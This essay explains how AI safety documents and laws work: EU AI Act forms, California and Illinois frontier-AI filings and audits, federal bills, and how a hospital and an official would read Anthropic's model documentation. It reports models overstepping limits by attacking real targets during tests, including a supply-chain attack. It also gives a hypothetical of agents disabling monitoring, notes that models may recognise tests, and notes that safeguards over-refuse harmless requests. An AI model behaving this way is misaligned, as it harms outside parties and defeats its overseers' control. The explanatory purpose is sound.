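The third reason is candour, since people write more guardedly when they expect journalists and opposing lawyers to read the result. Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, US pilots have reported near misses and their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes identifying details before releasing the reports. An AI company's lawyers are more likely to leave in a sentence like "we don't know why our monitoring missed this" if only a state office will read it.

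Fewer people can spot a mistake in a confidential filing. A watchdog like the Midas Project can't challenge it, so the regulator's own staff have to notice any problem. Outsiders can't tell whether the staff noticed a problem or even read the filing.

### The EU's Model Documentation Form

The EU published its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. The Code's three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, give developers a way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to meet those duties in some other way, as Mätzler points out in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

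The transparency chapter comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that covers the model's properties, licences and uses, its training process and data, and the computing power and energy involved. Crosses beside each item show who it is for. According to the form, developers give some items to companies building on the model without being asked, but they give authorities theirs only on request, and the request must state its legal basis and purpose.

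A company building on the model receives the acceptable use policy, for example, and information about the kinds of input the model takes and the software needed to run it. Only authorities receive details such as the computing power used in training, the energy consumed, and the methods the developer used to detect bias in its training data.

It is odd to reserve the last of these for the AI Office, since a vendor that builds software to rank job applicants would probably have more use for it. The vendor can ask for it, because signatories have to publish contact details for requests from such companies, and can complain to the Commission about a suspected breach of the Act. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened two days before the enforcement powers began.

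Authorities can also use the form to investigate the vendor. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* mentions high-risk systems built on another company's model, a category that includes most hiring software. A national authority investigating why the software rejects older women could ask the AI Office to get the relevant items from the model's developer, which makes this form the only confidential document described here that might help a job applicant.

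### The Model Report

The safety and security chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, so the EU's rules cover some models that SB 53 doesn't.

According to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, a signatory identifies the risks of such a model before releasing it in the EU or significantly updating it. The signatory estimates how likely and severe the risks are and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards. CSET thinks this process goes far beyond current industry practice.

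The developer then submits a Model Report to the AI Office, normally by the time the model reaches the EU market. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the report describes the model, the risk assessment and the safeguards. The developer also has to justify its decision to go ahead by explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin is left, what would make the justification fail, and how it made the decision.

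Suppose a developer finds that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but that its filters stopped every dangerous request in testing. In its Model Report, the developer might argue that the filters make the risk acceptable, and state that this argument would fail if someone found a prompt that reliably got past them. The AI Office then knows to watch for such a prompt, and can ask why the model is still on sale if someone publishes one.

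A Model Report has to address whether the safeguards are strong enough, not just whether they are stronger than the last model's. A system card can contain the same test results without that argument. But the developer still decides what counts as acceptable, and the public sees at most a summary of its reasoning. That seems backwards, since detailed test results are usually more sensitive than the argument built on them.

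since detailed test results are usually more sensitive than the argument built on them.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The office's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, and order a developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

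The Commission quickly used the first of these powers, requesting information. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described them two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The questions covered how developers protect models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

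A developer that ignores a request gets a second one, and then risks a fine for not answering.

The requests became more pointed after agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, reports that the AI Office wrote to both companies because it considered their voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission followed up in November by asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result.

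In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By early December, the Commission had announced no fine, restriction or recall over the incidents.

One obstacle may be the Act's scope. The Act regulates developers that put models on the EU market, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing.

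Staffing also limits how much the EU AI Office can check. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The campaign group Pour Demain considers the planned staffing inadequate and wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Pour Demain also helped write an open letter, summarised by Uuk, that asks the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. The most demanding duties currently depend on what developers declare about themselves, and a Model Report could contain errors that 40 people would struggle to find.

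### California's confidential filings

SB 53 requires two kinds of filing that the public can't read, alongside the framework and transparency reports that it can.

The first is a summary of any assessment a large frontier developer makes of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The developer must send this summary to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing.

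These summaries matter because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company has used it. For example, a developer might let several hundred agents write and test its code overnight. Its staff might then test whether the agents can switch off the monitoring software, and find that they do so in 3 of 2,000 trials. No transparency report would be due, because the developer hasn't released the model, so the quarterly summary may be the only way anyone in government learns of the result.

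The developer writes the quarterly summary, so the office could receive only a paragraph stating that the company tested its monitoring and found the risk low. The public can't find out whether any summary mentioned the losses of control alleged in California's suit against OpenAI, because the state's public-records law doesn't apply to the summaries.

The second kind of filing is a report of a critical safety incident. Any frontier developer, large or small, must report one to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an authority that can respond, such as the police, within 24 hours.

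California's fifteen-day reporting deadline is slow for a cyberattack, and the state didn't require a report on the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI did notify the EU of the attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv. The EU's Code counts a serious cybersecurity breach as a serious incident even if nobody is hurt, which is much closer to what most people would mean by the term, and it sets a five-day deadline for reporting one.

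From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, with the details anonymised and combined. Because so few companies are covered, the office may have to either leave out almost all the detail or let readers work out which developer was involved.

### Illinois and the first compulsory audits

Illinois copied most of California's law and added the audits that California's legislature had removed. The bill, SB 315, passed the state House unanimously, and only five senators voted against it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to the Daily Herald, a local newspaper.

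The duties start at different times under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Duty | Start |
|---|---|
| Transparency reports with new models | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | 1 January 2027 |
| Registration with the state | 1 January 2027 |
| A published frontier AI framework | 1 January 2028 |
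| Yearly outside audits | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large frontier developer, if that is later |

The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. That includes following its own framework, publishing complete transparency reports, sending the internal-use summaries and not making misleading statements. The 72-hour rule for incidents is in a different section, so the auditor doesn't have to check it.

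For example, a developer might promise in its framework to allow two weeks of outside testing before each release, but the auditor sees from the testers' contracts that they had four days. The audit report would describe the deviation, the developer's explanation and what the developer should change. If the developer had promised only four days, there would be no deviation to report. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have any real power.

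The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking.

Only the developer is required to keep the full audit report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If officials ask for the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted copy.

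Officials get the same redacted pages as the public, which is strange for an audit meant to help a regulator. Secrecy is usually justified on the grounds that officials can safely read what the public can't. The developer has to describe each redaction and keep the unredacted original for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit. But the state would need some reason to suspect a problem before suing.

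A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later violations.

### How this differs from an ISO audit

Auditors already visit a developer with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate every year. Some of the same records would also be relevant to an audit for a regulator, but the two audits assess different things.

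| | Illinois audit | ISO/IEC 42001 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs one | Every large frontier developer | Companies that want a certificate |
| Yardstick | The act and the company's own safety framework | The standard and the company's own risk criteria |
| Coverage | Catastrophic risk from all its frontier models | Any AI risk, within a scope the company chooses |
| Oversight of auditors | None set out in the act | Accreditation, if the certifier has it |
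| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | Usually a certificate and its scope |
| Penalty for serious failure | A fine | Loss of the certificate |

The fixed coverage is a big improvement because a developer can't leave out its most dangerous model. Publication is also an improvement, since readers of the Illinois report should learn roughly what the auditors looked at and where the company fell short. A buyer learns from an ISO certificate only that the company passed.

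Auditors are supervised more closely under ISO than under Illinois law. Illinois requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but nobody has to approve the auditors, and accepted standards for auditing a frontier developer barely exist yet.

Like ISO/IEC 42001, the Illinois act sets no limit on risk.

### Who is able to check a frontier developer

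*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment report of November 2026, starts from the problem that governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI early, but may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues see disclosure as a way to gather evidence in the meantime. The evidence is useful only if it's true, so they want officials to check it, and they call on California to strengthen the outside organisations that evaluate models.

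The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation makes the argument more bluntly, expecting California to enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases if there is no outside verification (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025)). That is plausible, because the attorney general can compare two public documents but can't tell from them alone whether a test result is false.

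SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra is some direct evidence that checking works. But SecureBio tested the model itself, and an auditor who only compares records with promises might have missed the problem.

The first worry is that too few people have the skills to do these audits. In 2025 California's legislators planned to delay audits until 2030 to give what the California Assembly called a "nascent industry" time to grow. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even the best outside assessments lack features that are standard in other industries, such as extensive use of non-public information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor.

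The higher levels matter because a yearly audit is slow for this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An auditor who arrived the following spring could determine whether the company had followed its rules for both, but by then customers would have been using the models for months.

Auditor independence is harder to ensure. Illinois forbids the auditor and developer from having a financial interest in each other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor. Very few companies count as large frontier developers, so an audit firm that upsets one client may lose a large share of its potential business.

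The experts also change jobs often. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. These moves show that companies, regulators and auditors all recruit from the same small pool. They don't make the report wrong, and the state needs people who understand the subject.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an "auditor of auditors", according to *Frontier AI auditing*, Altiorem's summary of the paper. This body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. Enron's accounts had passed an audit, which shows that a paid auditor's approval can be unreliable without supervision.

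Cost is the least convincing objection, at least for the companies covered by the Illinois law. Even if an audit cost $5 million, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a developer that had just passed the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The cost would be a serious problem for start-ups if a state extended the same duty to them.

Doubts about auditors' skill and independence are better addressed by supervising auditors and letting regulators read the full reports than by going without audits. The alternative is to rely on the developer's own account, and the developer has a stronger form of the same conflict of interest.

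### The federal deadline and the bills in Congress

The White House has set a much shorter deadline than the states for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump announced in October, had given them until 31 December 2026. Illinois gave the same companies almost 18 months' notice, and California's abandoned plan would have given them more than four years.

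A company can hire an auditor by the end of the month, but the audit's usefulness depends on what the auditors can see, who gets their findings, and whether a bad finding can delay a release. Every large developer would also be looking for an auditor in the same few weeks, which could worsen the shortage of skilled ones.

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues describe how the bills differ.

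| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsors | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Senator Schiff | Representative Trahan |
| Who tests or verifies | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Main control | Federal safety standards, with power to block a release | A licence before release | Power to block models, but no binding federal standards |

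Under the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, government staff would test models, so developers would not pay their own auditors. Testing would take place before internal use as well as before release, which would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack. But the government would have to recruit evaluators from the same small pool. Most of the bill's measures would also take 18 months to take effect, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

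It is the only one of the three bills with sponsors from both parties, though only one sponsor is a Republican. Hashim and colleagues call the bills an "immensely positive sign" but acknowledge that they are a long way from passage.

Developers are lobbying for their own versions of the legislation. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. He argues that the bill could make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

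Another proposal, a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, could stop the state audits before they begin. It would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*. If Congress passed it in 2027, the first Illinois audit might not happen until 2030.

A California bill called the Assure Act would place outside safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers, as Washenko (2026) reported on 7 December in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

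## One model seen through all five instruments

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), they are the same underlying model. Fable has "strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards" and is open to everyone, while Mythos has more permissive safeguards and is available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted. A test result for "the model" could therefore come from either one.

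Suppose two people read Anthropic's documents on Fable 5.2. The first works at a hospital that wants an assistant built on the model to draft replies to patients' messages for a nurse to check and send. The second is a California state official who has to brief a superior on whether the model could help someone carry out a major cyberattack.

### The short summary and the system card

Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, is the nearest thing to a short model card. It covers access, prices, safeguards and data retention, and has a table of test results, most of them for Fable. The hospital finds scores for coding, robotics, office work and reading charts, but none for answering patients. Most of the scores come from the model's highest effort setting, but a hospital that needs thousands of drafts a day might choose a cheaper one.

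According to the page, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to monitor safety. The hospital would be using Fable, so it needs to find out which privacy terms apply before it sends any patient messages.

The official gets more from the same page. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 percent on the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, up from 61.7 percent for Mythos 5.1, released only ten weeks earlier. On another test, CVE Rediscovery, the score rose from 78.3 to 89.6 percent. The table also lists 61 percent on CyScenarioBench for OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, but according to a footnote, each lab's score comes from different tasks, so the scores don't establish a lead for Anthropic. Fable, the version a criminal could sign up for, has no cybersecurity score.

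The system card goes much deeper, with chapters on severe risks, cybersecurity, safeguards, the safety of agents, and alignment. Mowshowitz (2026) works through them in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He quotes a passage about an exercise in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on difficult scientific tasks. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing only loosely relevant research.

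That warning is useful to the hospital because a draft reply could reassure a patient with advice meant for a different condition. The exercise can't show how often this would happen, because nobody in it was answering patients.

The hospital should also read the cards for earlier versions, which contain two findings more relevant to its plans. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, from June, reports weaker answers on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with them on claude.ai, its own chat service, through the system prompt, which is the set of standing instructions a product gives the model before the user types anything. The hospital's assistant would have a different system prompt, so it wouldn't include that fix. Fable 5.2 may no longer have the weakness, but it would be reckless to assume so, because some patients will write to the hospital about self-harm.

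The other finding, from Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, is that the safeguards blocked some harmless requests. The safeguards cover biology, so they might block patients' common questions about infections. A refusal is safer than a wrong answer, but the hospital needs to know whether the nurse will get a blank draft or a strange one when a request is blocked.

### What outside tests add for the official

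The same September card reports that testing found no jailbreak of critical severity. This is some evidence that a member of the public would struggle to get serious help from Fable 5.1 with an attack. But the testers had limited time, attackers can keep trying, and the result is for the previous version.

Outsiders have tested Mythos 5, released in June, in more detail. In one exercise, the UK's AISI had the model try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left internet access on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

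*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines the incident for AISI. The model had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with something that other people's software relies on. When the researchers recreated the exercise, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results.

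The official had asked whether the model could help a person attack someone. The incident suggests a second danger, that a model might attack the wrong target while its user is trying to do something legitimate. SB 53 covers this in principle, but only if the harm could reach the law's threshold for catastrophic risk. That threshold is measured in casualties and dollars, and none of the test scores can be converted into either.

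Any document about Fable is also of limited use to a state worried about cyberattacks. On 8 December, UK AISI reported that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, although neither completed the hardest one (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The institute also pointed out that users can strip the safeguards from such a model and that its developer can't recall it. In July, AISI had estimated that downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. If that gap holds, a downloadable model as capable as Mythos 5.2 could arrive between March and June 2027, and Anthropic's vetting would not restrict access to it.

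So the official can report that Fable could probably give a skilled attacker serious help if its safeguards are off. It is less certain how much help it would give with them on. The official should also mention that most of the detailed outside evidence concerns a version two updates old.

### The certificate and the legal documents

Anthropic's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate was 22 months old when Fable 5.2 came out. The hospital can learn something from it about how its supplier is run, so it is worth having in a purchasing file. If another company builds the assistant, that company's certificate would be more relevant. The official learns almost nothing about cyberattacks from either certificate.

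The next document is Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply with SB 53. The framework covers cyberattacks, among other risks, so the official can check what the company promised to assess and how it would respond to an incident. The hospital can skip the framework because a bad reply that injures one patient, though disastrous for the hospital, is far below the law's threshold.

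SB 53 also requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and the system card is the natural place for it. The card already contains the risk assessments and their results. It also covers outside involvement, with sections on AISI's testing and on a report about the model's capabilities by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic's launch post gives the release date. The official would still have to search for routine items, such as the supported languages.

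The official also has to work out which promises are legally binding. The card's chapter on severe risks applies Anthropic's voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and cybersecurity has a separate chapter. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 did not cross its second biology threshold, though he complains that readers can't tell what result would have crossed it. He rejects a similar decision about autonomy, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

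If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic misapplied its own voluntary policy. This would be a legal matter only if the compliance framework contains the same threshold, or if Anthropic's statements about the risk were misleading. The official would need to compare the policy and the framework before calling it a violation.

### The hospital's own test

None of these documents shows whether the assistant writes safe replies to this hospital's patients. The hospital has to find out for itself, and the NIST framework can help it organise the work.

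Under MAP 1.1, the hospital records the assistant's purpose, which is to draft replies to adults' non-emergency messages, with a nurse approving each one. Under MEASURE 2.3, it tests the assistant in conditions similar to those in which staff will use it.

Suppose the hospital takes 600 old messages and removes the names. Forty of the messages mention, often in passing, something that needed a phone call the same day. One patient asks for a repeat prescription and adds, in the last line, that her ankles have been swelling since Tuesday. The assistant drafts a reply to every message, and two clinicians grade the drafts.

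The assistant overlooks the urgent problem in 6 of the 40 messages where a mistake could put someone in intensive care. That is 15 percent of the urgent messages, although it is only 1 percent of all 600. With only 40 urgent messages to go on, the true rate for such messages could plausibly be between about 7 and 29 percent, so the hospital should look for more of them.

The hospital also needs to test the nurses, because the plan relies on them to catch bad drafts. A fluent, polite draft about a prescription may draw their attention away from the ankles. In a trial, the hospital mixes the six bad drafts into a normal day's work, and the nurses catch four. Two of the 40 urgent patients would therefore have received a letter instead of a phone call.

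The hospital might still use the assistant to draft replies about appointments and paperwork. It could send any message that mentions a symptom straight to a nurse and test whether the sorting works. Under MANAGE 2.4, the hospital names someone who can switch the assistant off.

The result won't stay valid for long. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 5.1 on 1 September and 5.2 on 9 November, with ten to twelve weeks between versions. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for people who build on the model, warns that it "behaves differently from earlier models in a few ways" and gives advice on refusals and on instructions written for earlier models. A hospital that wrote its system prompt for Fable 5.1 should rerun the 600 messages before it switches, and keep them in a form that makes this easy.

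### The five instruments side by side

The table applies to the instruments in general, including cases where the developer is much less forthcoming than Anthropic.

| | Model card | System card | NIST AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 | Frontier transparency report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thing documented | One model | A major model release or a product, with its safeguards | How an organisation handles AI risks | An organisation's management system | One frontier model and, for large developers, its catastrophic risks |
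| Author | Developer | Developer | NIST wrote the guide; each organisation writes its own records | The organisation; a certifier issues the certificate | Frontier developer |
| Main reader | People choosing a model or building on it | Researchers, journalists, officials and large customers | The organisation's own staff | Buyers and compliance staff | Officials, watchdogs and the public |
| Who must act | Builder or deployer | Developer before release, customers afterwards | The managers named in the records | Top management | Developer; the attorney general if it breaks the law |
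| Trigger for an update | None required, though a new version should have a new card | Usually a new release or a correction | The organisation's own schedule | Changes, failures and yearly audits | A new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Outside check | None required | Testers the developer invites, and anyone who can rerun a test | None by NIST | A certifier, ideally an accredited one | None required in California or New York; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 |
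| Consequence if false or missing | Usually only criticism | Criticism, and possibly a fine if SB 53 covers the statement | Usually none, though a company may lose a legal defence in Texas | Loss of the certificate | For large developers, fines of up to $1 million in California, and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |

Only some of these columns make the deployer mainly responsible for acting, and none gives the patient anything to do. The hospital would have to fill that gap itself, for instance by telling patients that software drafts the replies and giving them a number to call if an answer seems wrong.

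### How one document feeds another

Anthropic's documents depend on each other. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, argues at length, in numbered claims, that the risk from misaligned models is low. One section is Claude's own review of the assessment. The September system card for Fable 5.1 cites that report for a changed risk rating. The November card for 5.2 then treats alignment risk as a change from an earlier assessment, so Anthropic doesn't have to repeat the full argument.

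This saves a lot of repetition, but it can also carry mistakes into later documents. The August report lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, some of the reassuring results behind the earlier assessment are weaker than they look, and a November update that starts from that assessment has the same weakness. Someone who reads only the newest card would see how much had changed since the earlier assessment but might never look at the assessment itself.

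Test results in a card can also become evidence in an audit. An ISO auditor who samples the 5.2 release could ask for the test plan behind a published cybersecurity score, the raw results, and the record of who approved the release after seeing them. From 2028, an Illinois auditor could compare the same records with what the developer promised in its framework. Both auditors should start from the underlying records, because the published card is one of the claims they are checking.

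The hospital uses the card differently, as an input to its own risk record. One entry might look like this:

| Field | The hospital's entry |
|---|---|
| Known problem | Weaker answers on suicide and self-harm |
| Where it comes from | Anthropic's system card for Fable 5, June 2026 |
| Does it apply here? | Unknown; different version and different system prompt |
| Local test | 30 invented messages, graded by the psychiatry team |
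| Decision | No automatic drafts on this subject until the team has reviewed the results |
| Next review | Any change of model or system prompt |

The card gave the hospital a reason to run a test it might not have thought of. It did not supply the result.

The date and version in the second row matter too. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5, Anthropic corrected figures in three sections that had been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". It also changed the reported effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one test. The errors were small and Anthropic listed them openly, but a hospital that copied one of the mislabeled figures on the first day would have attributed it to a product with different safeguards.

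The hospital can also send information back. If it tells the vendor about the swollen ankles, the vendor can change the assistant's instructions, warn its other customers and report the problem to Anthropic, which could add a similar test to the next card. ISO/IEC 42001 has a control for outsiders' reports of harm, so a certified company that has applied it has a channel for this. Otherwise, it depends on someone at the hospital taking the initiative to send an email.

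### Four substitutions that fail

People under pressure to finish a purchase or a briefing tend to use the document they have in place of the one they need.

The first mistake is to treat an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that a model is safe. Anthropic announced its certificate 18 months before Mythos 5 attacked real targets during AISI's exercise. The auditors assessed the company's management, not the model, so the incident doesn't show that they did a bad job. The certificate gives some reason to expect that Anthropic would investigate such an incident, which it did.

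A hospital could also mistakenly file the system card as its own risk assessment. The card reports tests run without the hospital's instructions, nurses or patients, and the self-harm finding shows how much their absence can matter. The mistake is easy to make because the card is long, technical and written by people who know the model better than anyone at the hospital does.

When a sales brochure describes an assistant as "aligned with NIST", some buyers will think someone outside the company assessed it, though the claim is usually the vendor's own. After testing its 600 messages, the hospital could truthfully describe itself as aligned with NIST too. A second hospital that read only those words would learn nothing about the six missed messages, so it should ask for the test results instead.

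The official is more likely to make the fourth mistake, reading a legal filing as approval. Under SB 53, a developer can release a model the same day it publishes the transparency report. No one in the state government has to read the report first, and the developer doesn't need the state's permission, so California has not "cleared" Fable 5.2.

Government approval can determine who may use a model, which a transparency report doesn't do. Earlier in 2026, export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a set of US organisations only after the US government had approved it.
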